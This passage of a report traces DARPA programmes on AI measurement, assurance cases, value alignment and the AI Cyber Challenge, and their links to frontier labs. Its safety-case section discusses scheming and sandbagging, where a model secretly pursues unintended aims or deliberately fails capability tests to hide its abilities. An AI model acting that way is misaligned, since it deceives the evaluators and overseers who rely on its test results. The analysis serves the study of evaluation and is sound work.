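then one result says something about all similar questions. Suppose *L* is 2 and the model has a 0.9 chance on one question. On any rewording at a distance of 0.05 or less, its chance must be at least 0.8. With an *L* of 50, the formula would allow the chance to fall to zero. The method is therefore useful only if the researcher can find a small *L*, and a sensible distance for language is hard to define when the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a question.

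DARPA also argues that bad scoring has misled researchers about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. If a test counts a ten-digit answer as correct only when every digit is right, and the model's errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right half the time will almost never pass. At 90 per cent per digit it passes 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it passes 90 per cent of the time. Steady improvement per digit therefore looks like a sudden jump in arithmetic ability. A lab relying on a test scored this way could have little warning before a model crossed a capability threshold.

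Some AIQ teams develop the theory and others test it. Kitware is building a toolkit called MAGNET to check the theorists' predictions on full-scale models. By December 2025, a NeurIPS workshop had accepted Kitware's paper on "evaluation cards", which record what developers claim about a system and under what conditions. The paper concerns the design of evaluations and does not provide a guarantee about a model. DARPA promises on its programme page, *AIQ*, to work closely with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body. That work could bring AIQ's methods into government tests of frontier models, and perhaps from there to the labs.

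Ordinary statistics can already provide a guarantee, but a limited one. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent test, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which that chance is 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 1 per cent of the time. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise that bound to about 1.6 per cent. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million tests with no failures.

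The bound also depends on where the tests come from. If the 300 tests are 30 questions, each in ten wordings, they are not independent and the true bound is weaker. If 5 per cent of users write in a language missing from the tests, and the model always fails in that language, its overall failure rate can be almost 6 per cent even though it passed every test. The bound does not hold against a deliberate attacker either.

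Tests for dangerous abilities can also miss what a determined user could achieve. If a model fails all 300 attempts at a hazardous task, then by the same formula its success rate with those instructions and tools is probably below 1 per cent. But at a 1 per cent success rate, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A better prompt could also raise the rate. AIQ predicts how a model will perform in conditions like those DARPA specifies, whereas a lab needs to know the best performance anyone could get from it. A theory that worked at AIQ's second level would help with both problems, because it could predict a dangerous combination of skills before anyone found the right prompt.

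### Separate grades for proof and measurement

For proof, the link from HACMS to Anthropic is graded "contact", because Anthropic demonstrably knew of seL4. Even this grade is generous, since seL4's first proof was finished without HACMS. Anthropic's project is very unlikely to have depended on HACMS, because the field's main tools came from many countries and funders, and a model that could write proofs made the project possible. The evidence on proof does not support a grade for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

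Frontier labs may now also have some influence on DARPA's work. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from Galois, the company that created Ivory for HACMS, reports that Claude Code can complete many difficult proof steps but still needs an expert to manage the project. This shows that a DARPA performer has tried a lab's tool, but not that it used the tool in a DARPA programme, so this case gets no grade.

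AIQ gets no grade for influencing measurement at the labs, because there is no known link between it and any particular lab's tests. DARPA planned to test AIQ's theories on open models from companies including Meta, Microsoft and Google. If the teams followed that plan, the link from those companies to DARPA is "reuse", although DARPA used their models rather than their methods of measurement.

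## Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that explains why the evidence about a system justifies a conclusion, for example that a model is safe enough to release. Proofs about a lab's sandbox, test scores for its model and a report from its red team don't provide that explanation on their own. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence supports the claim, and an argument explains how. A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine the case if justified. When the main claim concerns safety, engineers usually call the document a safety case.

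A checklist shows only whether the developer took the required steps. DO-178C, the guidance for software in civil aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software (Bloomfield and Rushby, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025). Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues write in *CLARISSA* that checklists have a good record and tell developers exactly what to do, but hide the reasons for the requirements, which makes it hard to judge how much confidence a completed list deserves.

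A test report provides only evidence, for example that a model failed all 40 hacking tasks it attempted. A safety case would also have to explain why those failures mean that criminals could not use the model for a serious attack.

### How confidence adds up

Varadarajan and colleagues illustrate the parts of an assurance case with an electric light. The main claim is that the light works, and the argument is that it works if the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all sound. The argument also needs the claim that nothing else could go wrong. The possibility of a power cut would defeat that claim. Someone might also object that the bulb could soon burn out, but a label rating it at 10,000 hours would answer that doubt.

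Suppose an electrician is 95 per cent confident in each of the three parts, and the three judgements are independent. Leaving the further claim aside, the confidence that all three parts are sound is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

or about 86 per cent. The figure falls quickly as a case grows. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a seven-part fragment of a case about cyberattacks. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part, which they thought would be very hard to reach for judgements about the future.

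Independence often fails because one mistake can affect several parts. The electrician may have tested all three with the same faulty meter, or damp may have damaged both the switch and the wiring. Without assuming independence, confidence in the light could range from 85 per cent, if the three doubts never overlap, to 95 per cent, if they always coincide. The assumption therefore makes little difference in this example.

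Independence matters much more when two pieces of evidence support the same claim. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automatic analysis gives 90 per cent. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 99.5 per cent. If the analysis misses everything that testing misses, confidence stays at 95 per cent, which leaves ten times as much doubt.

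### ARCOS and CLARISSA

The Pentagon relies on human evaluators to decide whether software is acceptably safe. DARPA's *Automated Rapid Certification Of Software* (ARCOS) says the amount of evidence overwhelms them, so their evaluations are sometimes superficial or very slow. They must also reassess a component for every system that uses it. GE (2022), which led a $10.5 million ARCOS project, estimated that recertifying even modest code changes could take a year and cost $5 million. DARPA wanted tools that would generate evidence, track its origin, assemble it into an assurance case and assess how convincing the case was.

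CLARISSA was the ARCOS project of Honeywell, the research institute SRI, the University of Texas at Dallas and Adelard, a British safety consultancy. An engineer writes the case in Adelard's commercial editor, describing each claim by an object, a property and an environment. The software translates the case into a logic program, with evidence as facts and arguments as rules. A reasoning engine checks whether the main claim follows, whether claims contradict each other and whether defeaters remain unanswered, but people still have to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

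The team tried the tools on ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot for drones. The main claim was that the software was fit for surveillance flights inside a geofence, and the evidence included tests, reviews and formal proofs. Most of the defeaters the team recorded concerned weak justifications or missing evidence. DARPA was still developing ARCOS's technology in June 2024, according to C4ISRNet's *DARPA sees automated tools helping streamline software certification* (2024). Vanderbilt ISIS has since opened its portal of ARCOS tools to the wider community. Labs could therefore use them, but none is known to have done so.

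The method behind CLARISSA is called Assurance 2.0. Adelard and SRI, not ARCOS, funded its first version, according to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which mentions ARCOS only as a place where they planned to try the method. The paper already contains the main ideas: subclaims should logically guarantee the claim above them wherever possible, and authors should search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one.

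ARCOS funded later work on Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, credit the programme and the same contract as the CLARISSA paper. Another DARPA programme, ANSR, supported the 2025 report on confidence. DARPA therefore helped develop Assurance 2.0 but did not originate it.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Safety Cases*, proposed that AI developers break the vague claim that a system "won't cause a catastrophe" into specific outcomes, and argue that each is unlikely. They describe four kinds of argument:

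- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- Control: it could not do so given the safeguards around it.
- Trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge it to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as AI becomes more powerful. That autumn, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketched what such a case would contain, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans and colleagues, 2024) worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The template's main claim, that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, rests on the subclaims that the system would not make conventional attackers more effective and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

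The British government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the institute's researchers worked on the cyber template and sketched a control argument. The paper also reports that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases and refer to this research. Anthropic has also published reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR reviewed these reports in October 2025 and March 2026.

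The most detailed public example from a lab is a 2025 case by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

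The conclusion holds if the model lacks either ability, so only one of the two sets of test results needs to be right. If confidence in each result were 90 per cent and the doubts were independent, confidence in the conclusion would be 99 per cent. But the doubts are probably not independent, because a model could hide its abilities by deliberately failing both sets of tests, a behaviour called sandbagging.

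Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper offers a way to think about this problem. One measure of how strongly evidence *e* supports a claim *c* is

(*P*(*e* | *c*) − *P*(*e* | not *c*)) / (*P*(*e* | *c*) + *P*(*e* | not *c*))

where *P*(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Suppose a harmless model would fail a hacking test 95 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 5 per cent of the time. Failure then scores 0.9 as evidence of harmlessness. If the dangerous model would fail on purpose, so that its failure rate was 85 per cent, the score would drop to about 0.06. Bloomfield and Rushby seldom recommend calculating such numbers, but think that even rough estimates help to expose weak evidence.

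Bloomfield later joined a team that spent about four person-months examining DeepMind's case using Assurance 2.0. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the tests are moderately good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do the tasks DeepMind set, but only weak evidence that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use. It also concludes that DeepMind had not proved that the model was not sandbagging.

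DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be unusually good at hiding to do so. The reviewers also disputed this. They pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying faulty code. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

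DeepMind's published documents did not make clear whether the case had contributed to the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only research. The reviewers also had no description of the safeguards around the model or who would use it inside Google. Proposals for outside audits, such as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), would give reviewers access to such confidential information.

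### The British origin

The idea of a safety case is much older than ARCOS, which DARPA launched in 2019. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Bloomfield and Rushby date the requirement for an explicit argument to the 1970s and the two main notations for diagramming such arguments to the 1990s.

The AI papers drew on this British tradition. Clymer and colleagues introduce the safety case as a method used in "six industries in the UK", and follow British standards in choosing a notation. Buhl and colleagues take their definition from a 2007 Ministry of Defence standard and cite a history of UK safety cases. The cyber template uses Claims, Arguments, Evidence, the other notation from the 1990s. Bloomfield has written guidance on that notation and Assurance 2.0 builds on it, so the template and CLARISSA resemble each other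 partly because both draw on the same notation.

It is unclear whether any of the three papers also cites work from ARCOS. Such a citation would probably show only that its authors knew of the programme, because the British sources already supplied the definition, the notation and the reason for using safety cases. The evidence therefore fits the rival account, that the idea reached AI from British safety regulation and DARPA was one later sponsor, much better than it fits an origin at DARPA.

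However, the AI papers may have taken less from British engineers than their citations suggest. Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, complain that AI researchers mostly use safety cases to justify releasing a finished model. Engineers in other industries start the case during design and maintain it until the system retires. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues add that if AI developers borrow the name without the techniques, the method's record in other industries is no reason to trust it in theirs. Borrowing only the name would also leave less room for influence from CLARISSA, which was designed to improve those techniques.

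The link from ARCOS to Google DeepMind is graded "contact". Phuong clarified the main claim for the reviewers, and DeepMind could comment on a draft that applied Assurance 2.0 and was co-written by one of the method's inventors. The grade is not "reuse" because the outside team, not DeepMind, applied the method. On their undated overview page, *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby describe DeepMind's case as following no specific method. The grade would rise to "reuse" if DeepMind rewrote the case using a technique that CLARISSA had developed with DARPA funding, and to "adoption" if the new version then informed a release. Safety cases provide no basis for grading ARCOS's influence on Anthropic or OpenAI.

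A DARPA-funded project has also drawn on civilian research on AI safety. In a 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby withdraw their general advice to multiply the confidence in subclaims, because the result is usually far too low and barely reflects how the argument works. They show where multiplication is still correct with an example from Barrett, Fox and colleagues, who belonged to a taskforce run by the British group Arcadia Impact. In the example, a company must withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. Barrett, Fox and colleagues put confidence at 48 per cent that the company would detect a new kind of attack in time, 81 per cent that it would then revise its safety case, and 56 per cent that it would then take the system offline. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying them gives the right answer, about 22 per cent. The example gets no grade here because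 Arcadia Impact is not a frontier lab.

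## Alignment with human values and decisions

DARPA and the frontier labs both use "alignment" for making an AI system act as people want, but they mean different people. DARPA's In the Moment programme (ITM) tries to match a system to one trusted decision-maker. The labs try to give a general-purpose model good values and intentions, whoever is using it.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that shows how the two meanings of alignment differ. A car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. A language model without special instructions chose to treat the thief first. When the researchers told it to give great weight to moral desert, the idea that people's conduct should affect how others treat them, it chose the other patient. In ITM's sense, the second answer is aligned only if the medic whose decisions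 the model is meant to match would do the same. A lab, by contrast, has to decide whether a model with millions of users should rank patients by merit at all.

### Measuring how medics decide

ITM began with medical triage, where there may be no right answer about whom to treat first. For ITM, Turek (2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to a system. Researchers therefore measure a few attributes that affect a medic's choices, build systems that can imitate different combinations of these attributes, and test whether medics prefer a system that decides as they do. DARPA now describes the subject as aligning "super intelligence" to individuals, but the published experiments used ordinary language models, some of them small.

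In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested whether a written instruction was enough to change a model's choices. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios about six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and utilitarianism (here, saving the most people), and labelled the choices in each scenario as high or low in the attribute. In one scenario, six casualties reach a medic who has only an inexperienced assistant. The medic can treat three and leave three to the assistant, or share the care of all six. The first choice is labelled high in risk aversion. If the medic's three patients each had a 90 per cent chance of survival and the assistant's three a 10 per cent chance, while shared care gave all six a 50 per cent chance, both plans would save three people on average, but the number of survivors would vary less under the first.

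The instruction defined the attribute and described how someone high or low in it behaves. Hu and colleagues also tried a weighted vote, in which the model answered five times under the target instruction and five times under the opposite one, and the second set counted against the choices it favoured. They scored each model by how often it picked the choice that fitted the target. The model with the best overall score was a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters:

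| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | High target | Low target |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Instruction | 79.6% | 76.1% |
| Instruction and weighted vote | 83.0% | 86.4% |

Falcon, another open model, scored only 46.5 and 48.9 per cent with both techniques. Some attributes had very few scenarios (three for protocol focus, six for fairness), and the writers meant the labels to be obvious to people. The experiment is good evidence that some models can follow a stated preference, but weaker evidence that they can reproduce a real medic's judgement in a confusing situation.

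In Ravichandran and colleagues' later test on the same scenarios, four models given instructions without the vote averaged between 66 and 75 per cent. A model that ignores the target should score about 50 per cent, because its answer will match one of the two opposite targets. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than a Mistral model a tenth of its size, although Hu and colleagues had found early signs that larger models were easier to align.

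### An alignment score with two attributes

A real medic has several attributes at once. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) represents the target as a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each attribute. A language model rates every option on each attribute, and a formula then picks the option closest to the target. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the same method as part of the company's ITM work.

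Suppose the two attributes are merit focus, *m*, and affiliation focus, *a*, which is a preference for patients from one's own unit. If the target is (*m\**, *a\**), the distance to an option is

*d* = √((*m* − *m\**)² + (*a* − *a\**)²)

The distance *d* is at most √2, so 1 − *d*/√2 gives a score between 0 and 1. The first patient is a soldier from another unit who was hurt while helping others. The second is from the medic's unit and caused the accident. The language model rates treating the first patient at (0.9, 0.3) and treating the second at (0.1, 0.9).

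| Target | Score for treating the helper | Score for treating the unit's own soldier |
|---|---|---|
| Medic A (0.8, 0.2) | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Medic B (0.4, 0.9) | 0.45 | 0.79 |

The system treats the helper first when it is matched to medic A, and the other soldier first when it is matched to medic B. The formula reproduces the choice each medic would have made and does not assess whether medic B is being unfair.

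A single number per attribute can hide how a person varies. A medic who scores 0 in half the cases and 1 in the rest has the same average as a system that always scores 0.5, although the two never behave alike. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, therefore compare whole distributions. They use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions, *P* and *Q*, lie from their average, *M*:

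JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*)

KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap, as in this example. The drawback is that estimating a distribution takes more data. Cohn and colleagues thought an accurate profile needed 30 to 50 questions per person, but their first full trial had about 12 per attribute.

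### Do people delegate more readily?

That trial found no significant link between alignment and trust. It had 32 participants, including military medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, and tested two attributes, concern for the number of lives saved and concern for patients' later quality of life. Cohn and colleagues then ran another study with simpler scenarios, in which alignment predicted trust and delegation for lives saved but not for quality of life. When they rescored the same data with a new method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. They developed that method after seeing the weak result, so the rescored finding needs to be confirmed in a new sample.

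Two other ITM studies support the link. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (2025), Smith, Bedoya and colleagues showed triage decisions to 263 civilians with no medical training. When the system's choices matched a participant's own, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. Leaving out explanations seemed to lower trust, but that result could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

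The most relevant evidence is *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a study by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, who are the programme's own evaluators. They measured four attributes in 64 military medical staff and showed each of them decisions by well-matched, badly matched and baseline systems. When forced to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, participants preferred to delegate to the aligned system 85 per cent of the time. That equals the target Kitware gives for ITM's second phase, which began in April 2025. However, the correlation between alignment and trust ratings was only about 0.23, which corresponds to roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust, so most of that variation must have come from other factors.

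Participants in Cohn and colleagues' studies did not know whether a decision-maker was human or artificial. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an announcement by the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, reports that the same was true of British trials using ITM's methods in October 2025, but gives no results. Hiding this isolates the effect of alignment, but medics may be less willing to delegate when they know that the decision-maker is a machine. People may also simply trust whoever agrees with them, in which case a medic who unfairly favours colleagues might delegate most readily to a system with the same fault.

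### ASIMOV's ethical benchmarks

ITM concerns how a particular person would decide, while ASIMOV concerns whether an autonomous weapon can act ethically in a given military situation. The benchmarks described in DARPA's *ASIMOV* have to cover both a scenario's difficulty and a system's readiness, because a drone that behaves well in 95 per cent of tests over empty desert may be less ready for a city than one that behaves well in 80 per cent of tests over a crowded market. The ASIMOV programme does not build weapons or the algorithms that run them.

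DARPA gave contracts to seven organisations in December 2024 and promised to make the resulting tools public. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said at the time, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." According to its partner Duality, CoVar represents scenarios and the commander's intent as networks of linked facts, from which software can generate simulations. Saab described increasing the stress on a system step by step. Kitware received $3.9 million for a benchmark that combines military ethics, the laws of war and the commander's intent (Kitware, 2024).

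*REBAR* (2026), short for "Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness", is probably one published product of ASIMOV. Its acknowledgement credits DARPA without naming a programme, but its subject closely fits ASIMOV. It is unclear whether any military tester has adopted an ASIMOV benchmark.

Google DeepMind has a separate benchmark, also called ASIMOV, for the safety of robots. *ARC* (2026), a paper on rules for deployed robots, reports that the company built the second version's findings into its Gemini Robotics 2 release in July 2026. Every leading model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had a violation rate of at least 30 per cent when it had to consider a robot's physical limits, the laws of physics and visual information together. There is no sign beyond the name and the dates that Google took anything from DARPA. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military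 Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) came out more than a year before Google's first version, but both are named after Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer who invented the Three Laws of Robotics. The known citation goes the other way, from *REBAR* to Google's benchmark.

### How the labs align their models

The labs' basic method is training from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. If it gives answers A and B the rewards *r*_A and *r*_B, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

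*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, the reward model learns to score A about 0.41 higher, and further training pushes the language model towards A for everyone, including the 40 per cent who prefer B. Adams and colleagues object that such rewards can reflect preferences only on average. This is less of a problem for many of the labs' purposes than for ITM, because a model should refuse to help with a bioweapon whatever the user prefers.

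Labs also write down how a model should behave. Anthropic introduced constitutional training in December 2022. In this method, a model criticises and compares answers using a list of principles, and the results become training data. OpenAI's Model Spec describes intended behaviour and ranks instructions by their source, so that a user cannot override the company's most important rules.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced Google's ASIMOV benchmark, goes further by having a model improve the rules. Given a rule, the model generates a situation where the rule might give the wrong answer and writes an amendment that makes the rule more general. The situation then becomes a test question.

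The dates rule out ITM as a source of the labs' basic alignment methods. OpenAI's best-known paper on human feedback appeared in March 2022, the month DARPA announced ITM, and Anthropic published its constitutional method six months before DARPA chose ITM's teams. It is unclear whether later constitutions and specifications draw on DARPA-funded work.

If ITM has influenced the labs, it most likely did so through research on pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI to serve people with different values. Kitware counts 60 ITM publications with its university partners, including nine at ACL and five at ICML in 2025, and lab researchers follow both conferences. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines a "steerable" model as one that faithfully reflects whichever permitted attribute the user selects. This is close to ITM's aim, but it is unclear whether DARPA helped fund the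 paper.

### An unlawful order

A system can have a high alignment score and still commit a war crime, because the score measures only how closely the system resembles the commander. If a commander orders a drone to strike a working field hospital, which the laws of war protect, a system matched to the commander's orders would attack. A system matched to the commander's measured habits might refuse if the commander had always spared hospitals before and gave this order in anger. But if the commander habitually ignored the law, a perfectly matched system could attack a hospital without any order.

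Hu and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could use similar methods for harmful purposes. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* points out that someone has to decide which attributes users may select. In this case, someone other than the commander has to set that limit.

A model with good general values should refuse the order, whoever gives it. It could still misjudge the facts, since a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy fires from it and ignores a warning. One could also object in principle that the model's values would come from a company, whereas a commander answers to a government. That is a good reason for the model to defer in doubtful cases, but a poor one for it to obey plainly unlawful orders, which soldiers must also refuse. Stopping the drone regardless of its values is a matter of control, and a lab's contract may forbid such uses anyway.

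ASIMOV's designers want to measure adherence to both the law and the commander's intent, which can conflict. If a benchmark weighted them equally, a drone that obeyed an unlawful order would score 1 for intent and 0 for law, a drone that refused would score the reverse, and the two would tie. Changing the weights would break the tie, but enough obedience could still make up for a crime. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes deriving such weights automatically for attributes that include force protection and proportionality, the legal rule against excessive civilian harm. A safer design would give a system marks for following intent only if it acted legally.

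### Grades

ITM and ASIMOV are not graded for influence on frontier labs, because there is no known specific link between either programme and a lab's alignment training or written rules.

In the other direction, the link from Meta to ITM is "reuse". Hu and colleagues got their best results from Llama 2, which Meta had already trained on human feedback. A Mistral model without that training did almost as well, so ITM did not depend on Meta. OpenAI's link to ITM is "contact", because Hu and colleagues cite its work on human feedback mainly to explain how their own approach differs. Google DeepMind's link to DARPA's work on ethical benchmarks is also "contact", through the reference in *REBAR*.

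## The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) is the clearest documented case of DARPA and frontier labs working together. DARPA named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as collaborators when it launched the contest in August 2023, whereas for most of its programmes the evidence of a link with the labs comes from acknowledgements and citations. It ran until August 2025, with support from ARPA-H, a government agency for high-risk health research. However, the contest's purpose was to protect ordinary software with AI, so it could have succeeded completely without changing how any lab keeps its own models safe.

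### What the systems had to do

Each team built a cyber reasoning system, which finds and repairs security flaws without human help. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016), these systems worked on simplified programs in an artificial environment. AIxCC used real open-source projects written in C and Java, including the network analyser Wireshark and some healthcare software. The organisers planted flaws in these projects, mostly modelled on past ones.

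*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final written by organisers and members of three teams, describes four tasks taken from a developer's routine. A system had to scan a whole program before a release, scan a proposed change, judge whether another tool's warning was correct, and group together its findings that concerned the same flaw.

Most teams combined language models with fuzzing. Fuzzing alone seldom gets past a strict file format, because a random change to a spreadsheet file usually makes it unreadable. A language model can read the source code, work out the format and write a short script that produces a valid file designed to cause a crash. If the program crashes, the crash proves the flaw exists. A model then writes a patch, and the system rebuilds the program and checks that the crash has gone and the program still works.

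### Scoring

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Input that proves a flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on another tool's warning | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle linking related findings | −7 to 7 |

DARPA (2025) explained before the final that a patch would earn three times as many points as finding the flaw. Proofs, patches and verdicts earned full points if submitted immediately and half at the deadline. A bundle that linked these submissions incorrectly lost points because it would waste a developer's time.

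The organisers also cut a team's points on a challenge if many of its submissions there were wrong. Accuracy of 50 per cent cost a team 6 per cent of its points, and accuracy of 40 per cent cost it 13 per cent. These figures fit the formula

multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of submissions that were correct. Suppose a system proves and patches a flaw immediately, for 2 + 6 = 8 points. If half its submissions on that challenge are wrong, it keeps 7.5 points. If four in five are wrong, it keeps 4.7. The rule tolerated some guessing, but it still decided second place. Before penalties, the security company Theori had about 227 points and its rival Trail of Bits had 220, but Theori finished 8.7 points behind.

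### The labs' contribution and the results

For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $50,000 in credits to every team. All three also provided technical support and smaller credits for the semifinal. Microsoft gave cloud credits and expert advice. Google's *Supporting competitors for DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* also lists help from its security experts.

Forty-two teams entered the semifinal. DARPA had paid seven small companies $1 million each to develop their systems, and the seven teams that reached the final won $2 million each (DARPA, 2024). The final added prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, bringing total development funding and prizes to $29.5 million.

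DARPA reports these combined results for all the teams:

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The teams also supplied 11 patches for real flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. Its page still describes the 68 per cent patched as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but it is a share of all 63. The teams patched 80 per cent of the 54 they found.

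DARPA's best-known figure is a cost of about $152 per task. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent $359,000 on computing and models in the final round. At $152 each, that is about 2,400 successful tasks, so many of them must be submissions about the same flaws. The cost per distinct flaw, planted or real, was about $5,000 across the seven teams. That is still cheap for a serious flaw, but it excludes the prizes and two years of development.

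Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 210.7 for Theori. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability, so the ranking is a poor guide to whose methods were best. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, probably because Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space and crashed their systems.

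### Where the teams and their code went

The rules required finalists to release their systems as open source, according to Team Atlanta's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025). Four teams did so on the day of the results, and the others followed. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams that integrated the technology into important software. The systems were built for large cloud budgets, so small projects would find them hard to adopt. There is no sign that any frontier lab uses the systems' code to test its models.

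The strongest later link is with Microsoft, which is a comparable lab because it trains its own models. Several members of Team Atlanta, including its leader, Taesoo Kim, joined the company. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) introduces their bug-finding system, MDASH, and states that it is built around lessons from the contest. In MDASH, more than 100 specialised agents look for flaws, others argue about whether each finding is real, and a final stage tries to trigger the flaw. The system helped researchers find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows. In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, Kim said that "every single activity that we've done at Microsoft was influenced by AIxCC".

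Google's link to the challenge is narrower but also explicit. Team Atlanta's system found a real bug in the database engine SQLite at the semifinal. Big Sleep, a joint project of Google DeepMind and Google's security researchers, then tested its own agent on SQLite to see whether it could find something more serious. The agent found a flaw that an attacker could probably have exploited, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day (Google Project Zero, 2024).

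OpenAI launched Patch the Planet, a scheme to help open-source projects fix bugs, in June 2026 (Moon, 2026, in *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). It is part of a larger programme that offers defenders $1 billion in credits. In OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the link to the scheme leads to the website of Trail of Bits, the AIxCC runner-up. It is unclear whether the scheme uses the system Trail of Bits built for the contest.

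Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) lists AIxCC first among several signs that AI had reached a turning point in cybersecurity. The others include criminals' use of Claude for extortion and espionage. Anthropic cites these signs as reasons to speed up defensive work, and it had assigned researchers to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching flaws. The model came out less than two months after the AIxCC final, so this work may well have started before the results.

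### Changes to the labs' rules

OpenAI has linked a change in its usage policies to AIxCC. In January 2024, it removed their ban on "military and warfare" uses. The company told Engadget that it was already working with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old wording left it unclear whether such work was allowed (*OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*). Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at Trail of Bits, was among the critics in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). She thought the new policy emphasised legality over safety.

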